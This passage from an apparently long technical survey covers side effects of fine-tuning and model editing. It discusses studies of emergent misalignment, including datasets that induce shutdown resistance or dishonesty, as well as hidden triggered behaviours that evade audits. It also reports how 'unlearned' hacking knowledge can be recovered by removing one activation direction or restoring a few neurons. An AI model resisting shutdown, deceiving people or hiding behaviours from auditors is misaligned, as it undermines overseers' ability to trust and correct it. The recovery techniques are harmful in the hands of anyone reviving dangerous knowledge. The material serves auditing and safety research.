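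The protocol in the previous section orders test inputs by their distance from the edit. For a model trained on insecure code, it would put other programming tasks first and questions about politics near the end, probably with the fewest prompts, but the important side effect appeared on the inputs farthest from the edit.

People aren't good at guessing where such leaks will appear. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search that produced 6,575 datasets which read like ordinary training data but cause an unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers tried to predict a behaviour caused by each of 64 datasets, they were right 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, so it may be worth asking one to suggest test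 prompts.

The search favoured datasets with unpredictable effects, so ordinary training data is probably easier to judge. But datasets that weren't selected this way can also have unexpected effects. Ye and colleagues cite a business-skills dataset that turned out to have made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest when Anthropic used it in training.

The size of emergent misalignment is harder to establish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when different judges score the same outputs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but largely because their responses differed in length. With lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. These results are compatible with the finding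 that many kinds of model can become misaligned, but they are a reason to be careful with any single percentage.

### Teaching only the narrow task

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. When they trained it on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it also gave misaligned answers to general questions. They then tried two remedies.

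The first was to mix in examples of good advice on other subjects. The second was to add a KL penalty. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with a good answer and a bad one. Training then penalised any divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model on these texts, so the texts acted as identity pairs with soft targets.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
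|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Mixed 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty on other subjects | Up to 65% | 0% |

No mixture of training data taught the model the narrow medical behaviour without also misaligning it in general. When bad advice made up a sixth of the data, the model was already misaligned in general, and below that it learned neither behaviour effectively. The KL penalty kept the medical behaviour at full strength.

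The comparison doesn't show which feature of the penalty made the difference. The mixture contained only good answers, while the penalty also covered bad ones, which are hard negatives, much closer to the edit than ordinary good advice. The penalty therefore constrained what the model would write after an answer had started to go wrong. It could also be much stronger. The best narrow steering vector needed a KL weight of a million, although this weight can't be compared directly with a mixing ratio.

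Other studies disagree about whether mixing other data into training prevents emergent misalignment. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 and traced much of the disagreement to the standard test, whose results depend on prompt length. No single property of the mixed-in data explained the rest.

Kaczér and colleagues also studied KL penalties and mixing in 2025, as defences that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. Such a service also has to handle harmless requests, and a KL penalty would predictably interfere with some of them. For example, if a customer wants a model to write more formally on every subject, identity pairs from other subjects work against that change.

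A behavioural test can also miss a penalty that is too weak. With a low KL weight, some of Turner and Soligo's models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but scaling up the fine-tuned weights made the misalignment appear. The models had learned the general behaviour, and the penalty had kept it too weak to affect their answers. Models trained with a higher KL weight stayed narrow even after scaling.

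### Why the general version is easier to learn

The narrow behaviour was also less stable. When Turner and Soligo took a narrowly misaligned model, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data, it became generally misaligned. For a steering vector and for LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data than the narrow one with a smaller change to the weights, and random noise in those weights harmed it less.

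Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a different method in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They varied the learning schedule, hoping to reach a different solution, but found no strong run that was better aligned overall and fitted the narrow data as well.

It is odd that a model should give worse medical advice by becoming worse at everything. One of Turner and Soligo's team suggested, in the discussion below their post, that the narrow model has to recognise medical questions and pays heavily when it fails. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.6, so its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. The narrow model gives it 0.7 on the nine questions in ten that it recognises as medical and 0.01 on the other one. Its average probability is slightly higher, at 0.63, but its loss is

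0.9 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.01) = 0.32 + 0.46 = 0.78

One reader objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions, so the failures should be rare. Another thought that a change of personality is easier to learn than a rule about when to apply it. The researchers hadn't tested the first explanation, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the question is still open.

### One push for every input

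An earlier proposal is that the general solution might be a constant steering vector inside the model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that generalise in surprising ways. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in many scenarios can describe itself as a risk-taker, although no training example calls an option risky. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning often does little more than add such a vector.

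Wang and colleagues' main evidence comes from LoRA adapters trained on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of these vectors lay along the same line, with cosine similarities close to 1 in absolute value. The adapter effectively used one direction, although its rank of 64 allowed up to 64 independent ones.

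Cosine similarity ignores length, so this doesn't show that the push was equally strong everywhere. Wang and colleagues also averaged the vectors and added the result to the original model as a constant. On a task about numerical functions, this reproduced the adapter's effect in early layers, though less reliably. Vectors they trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on all the tasks except the backdoor ones, where neither generalised well. For the tasks about functions and places, however, they added the vector only at particular codewords rather than at every token.

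These tasks weren't about emergent misalignment, but Zhang and colleagues later found moderate to high similarity between the activation shifts on a misaligned model's training prompts and those on its test prompts. A shared direction would help explain why the effects of training on bad medical advice spread so far. If the easiest way to make such advice more likely is to push every activation towards "harmful", the push will also affect conversations about politics, and the medical data contains nothing to discourage that.

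#### How identity pairs oppose it

Identity pairs on other subjects do count against it, because a constant push changes the model's outputs there. The cost of the KL penalty grows with the square of the push, so it barely resists a small one. If a push of size t lowers the training loss by gt and raises the average divergence on the identity set by ½ct², the total is lowest at

t = g / (λc)

Increasing λ tenfold reduces the push to a tenth of its size, but no increase brings it to zero. This fits the finding that a weak penalty left a faint general misalignment that scaling could bring back. As the model finds narrower ways to lower the training loss, a general change can lower it by less, so g also shrinks. This may be why the models trained with a strong penalty stayed narrow.

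One of Turner and Soligo's narrow solutions was a constant steering vector. Such a vector breaks any identity pair that holds activations fixed, but their penalty compared the model's outputs, which can stay the same if later layers respond to the vector only in a medical context.

In a similar case, Wang and colleagues trained a constant vector that made a model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes the queries in later attention layers to match information that only the trigger's tokens carry. When they restored the original model's queries in those layers, the trigger stopped working.

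An output penalty can miss an internal change that is present on every input but affects the output on only a few. Researchers who have looked for such changes in fine-tuned models have found them easily.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the change in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, so perfectly narrow fine-tuning would have produced an average change of zero.

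Instead, the average difference was related to the training topic. They translated it into words with Patchscope, a tool that inserts a vector into a prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the topic. They also added the difference back to the fine-tuned model at a higher strength. One of the models had learned to like cats from training on sequences of numbers. When they steered it this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its reply included a "cozy cat coffee".

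In a test of how much information the traces held, GPT-5 tried to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. Some versions of this auditor could only chat with each model as it was before and after fine-tuning, while others also saw the traces.

| Auditor | Identified the general topic | Got most of the details |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Traces, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
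| Traces and five prompts | 91% | 30% |

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, for instance, a model can lower its loss by always shifting its predictions towards baking. To check this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned activations along the trace with the same component from the original model. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. In two of them it also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, so the trace had been making those models slightly worse at predicting unrelated text. The third model's result is hard to interpret because replacing almost any direction disturbed that model.

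#### Does mixing in unrelated text remove the trace?

Mixing in web text weakens the trace. In one experiment, Minder and colleagues taught three small models false facts from 40,000 documents, mixed with different amounts of web text. Adding one web document for every ten about the false facts reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts, the auditor could no longer reliably identify the topic, though a few relevant words still showed up in Qwen3.

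Mixing in unrelated text also weakened the false facts, most clearly in Llama 3.2, whose trace disappeared at the smallest amount. The facts weakened much less in the other two models. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated text as possible without preventing the model from learning the intended fact.

This experiment used ordinary training text and no identity pairs. The formulas suggest that a KL penalty on web text would oppose the part of the trace that changes the model's predictions, but not a part that later layers ignore. Only a constraint on the activations themselves would oppose that part.

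The traces also seem to be specific to narrow training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. This matters because many laboratories test auditing methods on deliberately altered models. If the alteration is visible in every activation, a method that finds it may not work on a model that acquired the same behaviour more naturally.

### Recovering an edited fact from the weights

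Fact edits also leave traces in the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a ROME edit from the edited model alone, without the original matrix or the editing prompt. They wanted to identify the new answer ("Rome") and restore the old one ("Paris").

To name the new answer, they retrained the unedited weights in the same layer on 600 edited matrices. They trained the model to output each edit's new answer when given a fixed string of meaningless tokens, then swapped in edited matrices the model hadn't seen.

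To restore the old answer, they used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size. A ROME update is a rank-one matrix, often a large one, so it may account for much of the first few terms. They deleted up to 15 of these terms and checked whether the original prediction returned. The table gives results for the number of deletions that worked best.

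| Model | New answer named | New answer named, unfamiliar relations | Old prediction restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest term was almost the same as the edit, and deleting it alone restored 87% of predictions. In Llama 3, deleting one term restored only 5%, because the edit was spread over several terms. The method depends on the edit standing out from the rest of the matrix. Identity pairs might make that more likely, since the edit in the two-number example grew from 1.00 to 1.67 when it was constrained not to change the bystander.

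In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) trained a mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They trained it on thousands of edits at once to make the original answer more probable than the new one. A KL term kept the masked model close to the original, much as identity pairs would.

The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights. On edits that weren't used to train it, the mask made the old answer more probable than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the editor (ROME or MEMIT). Without the mask, the old answer was more probable in at most 7.2% of cases. A single mask can't contain the answers to facts that weren't in its training data, so those facts must still have been in the model.

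Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it. In their account, the edited layer sends such a strong signal that later attention layers concentrate on it, and the mask removes this excess. The over-attention that spoils answers about an edited subject may therefore be part of how the edit works. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

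When an old fact survives an edit, the edit is weaker than you would expect from its success rate. This isn't leakage, because the tower's location is in scope. The usual tests miss the surviving fact, as they miss hidden side effects, because they check only the model's ordinary output.

### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning raises the same problem, and the stakes are higher because developers may use it to remove dangerous knowledge. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a study in which a model seemed to have forgotten something when given standard tests, but the result changed when researchers reworded the questions or used strategic prompts.

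In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared individual neurons in publicly available models before and after the models were trained to forget material about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

A Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes some unlearned models that scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the standard test, which asks the model to choose A, B, C or D. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

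According to 新智元, the methods hid the knowledge in two ways:

- Some had effectively installed a switch. When the model read text about hacking, a disturbance spread through its later computation and scrambled the answer. For two of these methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%.
- Others let the model compute the answer and blocked it near the output. They did this by greatly increasing the activity of neurons that had been active on all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

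In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the right answers rank first again. The same report describes a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, who fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and then asked about others that couldn't be deduced from them. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its original level.

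Hiding dangerous knowledge still has some value because it stops casual misuse. But a developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on it, since anyone who downloads them can look for the switch that reveals the knowledge.

### Is an internal trace a side effect?

We have so far defined leakage as a change in behaviour, so a trace that never affects an output doesn't count. One reason to keep this definition is that internal changes can be harmless. If someone swaps two neurons in an MLP, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the activations change order but the model computes exactly the same function. Every weight edit also changes some activations, so a rule against all internal change would forbid editing altogether. Traces can also help a model's owner detect tampering.

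The main counterargument is that nobody can check every output, and a trace may be the only sign of a behaviour that the tests didn't trigger. Shone and Dunlap's study included an audit of fine-tuned models, 58 of which had hidden behaviours. 新智元 reports that one was trained to bring up Israeli food only in 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, but an auditor that could read the model's neurons identified it in all three attempts. Across the 58 models, Claude Opus 5.5 was right in 40% of audits when it saw only outputs and 75% when it also had neuron readings.

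A trace left by an edit can also affect the model's behaviour later. Turner and Soligo's weakly penalised models passed the test until someone scaled up their weights. In Oskin's experiments, a disturbance with almost no effect became important after a second edit that responded to it. A company that edits a model and gives it to others can't control what they do to it.

Some of these traces also affected behaviour, but too slightly for the usual tests to detect. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace from two models, the loss on web text fell, so the trace had been changing predictions there. Counting changed answers would probably miss this effect, but averaging the KL divergence over enough ordinary text would detect it.

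It seems best to report traces separately from leakage and to ask whether plausible later use could make them affect behaviour. A tester can scale the edit up and repeat the leakage tests, or train the edited model a little further without the identity pairs. A suppressed general misalignment would show up in either test. Swapped neurons would pass the leakage tests at normal strength, and there would be no edit worth scaling. Researchers who study a model's internals measure its activations, so for them any avoidable change to the activations is a side effect, whatever the model answers.

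## How much strength does specificity cost?

For a single layer, the strength an edit loses by protecting a bystander depends on the angle between the bystander's key and the target key. The edit loses no strength when the keys are perpendicular and becomes impossible when they are the same. Most cases lie between these extremes.

### The price of protecting one bystander

An edit to one number in a layer's output is a row of weights Δ, which shifts the number by Δq for a key q. Suppose the target key k and the bystander key p both have length 1, and the edit's length is at most 1.

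With no bystander to protect, the best edit points the same way as k and shifts the target by 1. To leave p exactly alone, Δ must be perpendicular to p, so the best it can do is point along the part of k that is perpendicular to p. If A is the angle between the keys, that part has length sin A. Therefore

greatest strength with p protected = sin A × greatest strength without

In the two-key example, cos A is 0.8 and sin A is 0.6. The edit (0.6, −0.8) has length 1. It shifts the target (1, 0) by 0.6 and doesn't shift the bystander (0.8, 0.6).

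| Angle between keys | Cosine similarity | Strength at a fixed size | Size needed for full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| 37° | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 26° | 0.90 | 0.44 | 2.29 |
| 8° | 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | No edit works |

Liu and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.04 between different subjects' keys in Qwen2.5. At that similarity, the loss of strength would be under 0.1%.

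Without the limit on size, an edit could reach full strength at any angle above zero by growing to 1/sin A times its original size. But a larger edit tends to shift unlisted keys further, so the limit is a crude way to contain damage to inputs that nobody thought to protect. An editor can make an edit specific by accepting either a weaker edit or a larger one. Turner and Soligo's narrowly misaligned models kept their strength but needed a bigger change to the weights.

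With several protected keys, A becomes the angle between the target key and the closest combination of them. Protecting another key can make this angle smaller but never larger.

### The curve between strength and leakage

Most editors tolerate some leakage. Suppose the edit may shift the bystander by L. It then has a part of length L along p and a part of length √(1 − L²) perpendicular to p. The target key's components in those two directions are cos A and sin A, so the greatest possible strength is

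L cos A + √(1 − L²) sin A

The table applies this to the two-key example. The last column shows an edit that ignores the bystander, scaled down to the same strength.

| Leak allowed | Greatest strength | Leak of the unprotected edit at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The first two columns form a curve, with one point for each penalty weight λ. The top row is λ = 0, and λ increases down the table. The edit loses 13% of its strength when the leakage is halved, and another 27% when the other half is removed.

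The last column shows why to compare methods at matched strength. Weakening any edit reduces its leak, even if the edit is no better targeted. Comparing the unprotected edit at full strength with the protected one at 0.6 therefore mixes the effect of lower strength with the effect of the constraint. When both are at 0.6, the unprotected edit leaks 0.48 and the protected one leaks 0, and the whole difference comes from the constraint.

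Comparing whole curves of leakage against edit strength is better still. One method might leak less than another on weak edits but more on strong ones, and a comparison at a single strength would miss that. Net scores, such as those for Edit-Ready Training, don't show the shape of the curve either.

In a real editor, stronger preservation can also make edits stronger over much of the range of penalty weights. *BetaEdit* tests six weights, from 0 to 10,000, for its penalty on changes to preserved keys, over 5,000 edits to Llama 3. With a weight of 0 or 10, both efficacy and specificity were close to zero because the accumulated damage had broken the model. Larger weights improved both, until efficacy fell at 10,000 while specificity stayed high.

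### What happens when the preservation term is removed?

A direct way to measure how much preservation weakens an edit is to drop the preservation requirement and see how much stronger the edit becomes. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) did this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* for an edit that makes models refuse harmful requests. Models often refuse such requests in English but answer them in languages with less training data.

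The edit changes only the weights of "safety neurons", MLP units that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. It brings their activations on harmful requests in other languages closer to their activations in English, by minimising

mismatch with English + γ × (squared change on harmless requests) + λ × (squared size of the edit)

The middle term uses harmless requests as identity pairs at one layer. Liang and colleagues tested the edit on Llama 3.2 1B with 313 harmful requests in each of eight languages. MGSM is a multilingual mathematics test, and M-MMLU tests general knowledge.

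| Version | Unsafe answers | MGSM | M-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.3% | 18.6% | 26.5% |
| Full edit | 17.5% | 18.4% | 27.2% |
| Without the harmless-request anchor | 17.3% | 11.0% | 26.0% |
| With the anchor only | 68.6% | 0.1% | 24.2% |

Using an anchor to protect harmless requests saved seven points on the mathematics test and barely reduced safety. The full edit gave only seven more unsafe answers out of 2,504 than the version without the anchor, so the two are nearly equal in strength. Liang and colleagues' figures don't support their description of the unanchored version as having weaker safety gains.

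The last row lacks a component labelled "Regular", which is most naturally read as the penalty on the edit's size, although the discussion treats it as a choice of anchor data. If it is the size penalty, the result fits the geometry well, because an edit can satisfy every listed constraint and still be large enough to badly damage the model's performance on everything else.

This is one small model that was already weak at mathematics. The full edit's strength also varied by language. Unsafe answers in Vietnamese fell from 31 to 4, but those in Hebrew rose from 109 to 115.

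### Choosing a better key

SUIT, the editor that removes widely shared directions from the target key, is the clearest case of a large gain in specificity with little loss of strength. Park and colleagues installed 1,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100, using only facts the model already answered correctly. They measured specificity as how much the model kept of what it already knew about neighbouring subjects, so an unedited model scores 100%.

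| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 | SUIT | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-J (6B) | AlphaEdit | 98.3% | 95.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | SUIT | 99.2% | 94.6% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | AlphaEdit | 97.1% | 91.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | SUIT | 99.2% | 91.6% | 72.3% |

On ZsRE, generalisation was about three points lower than AlphaEdit's on Llama 3 and GPT-J, but two points higher on Qwen2.5. All three models kept the first four tokens of their original answers to unrelated questions more often than they did with AlphaEdit. On Llama 3, for example, the rate was 39.8%, compared with 18.3%.

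Park and colleagues also found that, on prompts about neighbouring subjects, the widely shared part of the key accounted for 81% of AlphaEdit's effect at the first edited layer, 68% of MEMIT's and 2% of SUIT's. Much of the leakage from AlphaEdit and MEMIT therefore came from parts of the key that carry little information about which entity the prompt concerns.

Most of the gain in specificity came from restricting the key. On Llama 3, this restriction alone raised specificity to 74.7% but lowered generalisation from 88.7% to 77.9%. Restricting only the value gave 44.6% specificity and 83.8% generalisation. With both restrictions, specificity was 74.2% and generalisation recovered to 90.3%, so the gain in specificity did not require the drop in generalisation seen with the key restriction alone.

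SUIT also has a trade-off, controlled by a setting for how much of the shared part to remove. As Park and colleagues raised it, specificity improved steadily, while efficacy and generalisation fell only beyond some point, because removing too much takes away directions that the edit needs. They chose the value with the best combined score, apparently using the same arrangement of edits as in the main comparison, so the table may slightly overstate SUIT's performance.

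### Choosing a unit that is usually off

The formula with sin A doesn't cover edits to a single unit, which don't affect a bystander whenever the unit is off. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, tested how much this helps when the model's training encourages such units.

Each unit in Oskin's 12-layer model computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs either A × B ("A and B") or A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). Training pushes A and B towards 0 or 1 and penalises units that are active too often.

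Oskin edited each unit by adding a multiple of a token's embedding to the vector the unit writes when active, which promotes that token. Oskin adjusted the multiple until every edit had an efficacy of 2.0 nats. (On a log-probability scale, 2 nats is a factor of about 7.4.) Leakage was the KL divergence from the original model at positions where the unit wasn't active.

Oskin called a unit crisp if its output was nearly always within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Among 294 units, the crisper ones leaked less, with a rank correlation of −0.56. The median leak was 0.000045 for units whose output was within that range at 90% or more of positions. For units within it at less than half of positions, the median was 0.017, about 370 times as much. Units that were active more often also leaked more.

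Oskin then compared these units with those of a conventional model, again at matched strength.

| Layers | How many times less the legible model's units leaked |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.9 |
| 6–8 | 184 |
| 9–11 | 52 |

Edits to units whose output decoded to a recognisable token leaked more, with a correlation of 0.48. How cleanly a unit could be edited depended mainly on when it was active.

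These ratios need careful reading because the unit's own activity defines which positions count as off-target. If a unit for "France" is also active on recipes, changes to the recipes don't count as leakage. A unit that outputs almost exactly zero at off-target positions is also bound to do well on this measure. Over all positions, the average KL divergence was 0.019 for the legible model and 0.026 for the conventional one, a ratio of only 1.4. Oskin accepts this and concludes that the edits concentrate the change instead of reducing its total size.

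The structure also allows a narrower scope. Oskin set one unit's A to respond to "king" and its B to respond to "France". The unit's output reached 0.35 when both were present and was exactly zero when either was missing. A conventional unit adds its inputs before applying the activation function, so it can't isolate the combination this cleanly.

### Is the trade-off built in?

One interpretation of these results is that making an edit more specific weakens it because models reuse the same directions for many things, so no edit can change one without affecting the others. The other is that much of this loss of strength is avoidable, because editors change parts of the key or value that the edit doesn't need. In that case, they could leave those parts unchanged without weakening the edit.

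SUIT is the strongest evidence that edits are poorly aimed, since it more than doubled Llama 3's specificity and slightly improved its efficacy. The ablation by Liang and colleagues also supports this, because an edit lost almost no strength when it was changed to stop damaging the model's mathematics. Oskin's comparisons in the deeper layers support it too, though the reservation about what they count as leakage still applies.

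But some overlap remains however carefully an edit is targeted. In *RAVEL*, no method could separate a city's country from its language. SUIT's edits eventually weakened as it removed more of the shared part of the key, and even at its best setting, about a quarter of the neighbouring answers changed on Llama 3. Some of those changes may come from imprecise targeting, but nobody has shown how to avoid them.

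The two interpretations are compatible if most current editors fall well short of the best available tradeoff curve between strength and specificity. Such editors can become more specific while losing little strength until they reach the curve, after which further gains in specificity weaken the edit. The studies above suggest that AlphaEdit, at least, was far from the curve.

The amount of unavoidable overlap also depends on how the model was trained. In another experiment, Oskin penalised units for being active at the same time. A concept that had been spread over 562 entangled units became a single editable one, with no loss of quality on ordinary text. Sharing units probably helps a model combine familiar concepts in new ways, but Oskin hasn't yet measured whether the separated model is worse at that.

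### Each edit leaves less room for the next

A model that needs one correction usually needs more, and every installed fact is another key for later edits to protect.

If keys pointed in random directions, the loss of room would be easy to calculate. A random target key of d numbers has its squared length spread evenly, on average, over d perpendicular directions. Protecting m independent keys exactly closes off m of those directions, so

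average of sin² A = 1 − m/d

The table takes the square root of this for GPT-2 XL's keys, which have 6,400 numbers.

| Keys protected exactly | Typical strength left at a fixed size |
|---|---|
| 640 | 0.95 |
| 3,200 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 0.47 |
| 6,080 | 0.22 |
| 6,400 | 0 |

These figures are only illustrative, because real keys are far from random and editors penalise changes to earlier facts instead of forbidding them. But the problem does arise in real editors. *EvoEdit* (2025) points out that AlphaEdit's term for protecting past edits grows with their number. This constrains each new edit more tightly, so fitting the new fact conflicts with avoiding interference with old ones.

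#### Forgetting under repeated edits

Early editing methods did not address this problem. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. No sample included the same subject twice, so the facts shouldn't have conflicted.

With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded until a sudden decline, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits. But the score on neighbouring facts had been falling from the start, and the model was gradually losing facts from earlier edits. Someone who checked only whether each new edit worked would have had no warning of the decline.

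A single "disabling edit" often caused the collapse. Such an edit ruined the model even when Gupta and colleagues made it first, and it moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. With MEMIT, the model lost roughly a third as many facts. GPT-J collapsed only after about 1,400 MEMIT edits, and no single fact caused the collapse.

#### Why protecting old edits makes new ones stronger

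*BetaEdit* reports that after 2,000 single edits to Llama 3, an editor that added the earlier keys to the covariance matrix had an efficacy of 95.6%. An editor that did not add them had an efficacy of zero and had destroyed the model's general abilities.

Protecting the old keys preserves the old edits and also keeps the rest of the model working. *BetaEdit* attributes the second effect to a smaller total change in the weights. Unprotected edits keep pushing the weights in overlapping directions, so the total change grows quickly. Protecting the old keys steers each new edit away from those directions. The paper's proof assumes that the edits don't push the weights in opposing directions.

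Simply restricting each edit more was less effective. Doubling MEMIT's usual penalty weight slowed the growth of the total change but weakened the edits. Protecting random subjects instead of those already edited had the same two effects.

*BetaEdit*'s own editor protects the original knowledge and the earlier edits. The table gives its results on Llama 3 as the number of CounterFact edits grows. Specificity is low even before editing because the correct answer has to be the model's most likely token to count.

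| Edits | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Specificity before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96.8% | 70.4% | 19.0% | 22.3% |
| 5,000 | 89.0% | 62.4% | 15.1% | 21.6% |
| 10,000 | 73.2% | 57.4% | 10.2% | 21.8% |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT both scored zero on all three measures after 10,000 edits, so this is a real improvement, but strength and specificity still fell together. On ZsRE, the same editor still had 96.6% efficacy after 10,000 edits, so the limit depends a great deal on which facts are edited.

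### Several edits to one subject

Protecting old edits works only if the new keys differ from the old ones. Suppose a basketball player called James moves from the Lakers to the Warriors and also changes nationality. Both edits take their key from the end of "James", so the angle between the two keys is close to zero. If the editor preserves the first edit exactly, it has almost no strength left for the second. Without that constraint, the second edit will probably overwrite the first.

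*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for editing several facts about the same subject. It covers 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. The researchers tested six editors on three models, with the edits either all about one subject or each about a different one.

ROME, MEMIT and PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. The other three editors were barely affected, but they were already less effective. When the first and last edits in a sequence shared a subject, the first scored much lower afterwards, so the later edit had interfered with it. Duan and colleagues also compared the keys for pairs of MEMIT edits to GPT-J. When both facts were about one subject, the keys had a cosine similarity close to 1 and the first edit succeeded far less often.

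The usual tests of specificity would miss this. In a preliminary experiment, Duan and colleagues edited one, two or three facts per subject while keeping the total number of edits the same. Efficacy and success on paraphrases fell as the number of edited facts per subject rose, but the score on neighbouring subjects and the model's perplexity hardly changed.

*BetaEdit* tests the effect of overlapping keys when the subjects differ. It compares taking the key from the subject's last token, as usual, with taking it from the last token of the whole prompt. The prompt's last token is often a common word such as "is", which gives many edits similar keys. The table shows efficacy on Llama 3.

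| Where the key comes from | Earlier edits protected? | After 300 edits | After 2,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | No | 26.3% | 0% |
| End of prompt | Yes | 54.7% | 0% |
| End of subject | No | 79.7% | 0% |
| End of subject | Yes | 96.8% | 95.6% |

Protection helped in both cases at first, but the edits with overlapping keys still failed. This supports the view that part of the trade-off between strength and specificity is unavoidable, at least once the location where an editor reads the key is fixed.

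An editor could combine two facts about one subject by looking for a single new value vector that gives the right answer to both prompts, since one vector can hold several attributes. It would have to plan the two edits together, whereas the editors in these tests chose a value for each fact separately.

### Merging edits that people made separately

Hospitals might each want to correct a shared model without revealing their corrections to one another. Each could edit its own copy and send only the weight changes and some statistics to a server, which would merge them. Sugawara and Okada (2026), in *FedAlphaEdit*, tested this with AlphaEdit and found that the obvious way of merging makes edits both weaker and less specific.

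Several clients each made an equal share of 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. CollabEdit, an existing method, combined the results by multiplying each client's edit by a matrix of weights before adding them up. Specificity is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the model kept its original answer.

| Clients | Edit success | Loss of specificity compared with editing in one place |
|---|---|---|
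| 1 | 97.1% | None |
| 2 | 93.8% | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 87.3% | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 79.7% | 4.2 points |

Each client's edit satisfied AlphaEdit's null-space constraint almost perfectly, but the merged edit didn't. The two-key example shows how this can happen. The edit (0.6, −0.8) doesn't shift the bystander (0.8, 0.6). If a merge matrix halves the edit's second number, the edit becomes (0.6, −0.4) and shifts the bystander by 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24. Another client's error could cancel this shift only by chance.

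The loss of strength has the same cause. CollabEdit's matrices exactly cancel part of MEMIT's formula, so the server can recover what MEMIT would have produced with all the facts in one place. AlphaEdit's formula has a different term there, so the cancellation fails, which distorts the edits.

Sugawara and Okada derived matrices that match AlphaEdit's formula, and compared the result with several other ways of merging ten clients' edits.

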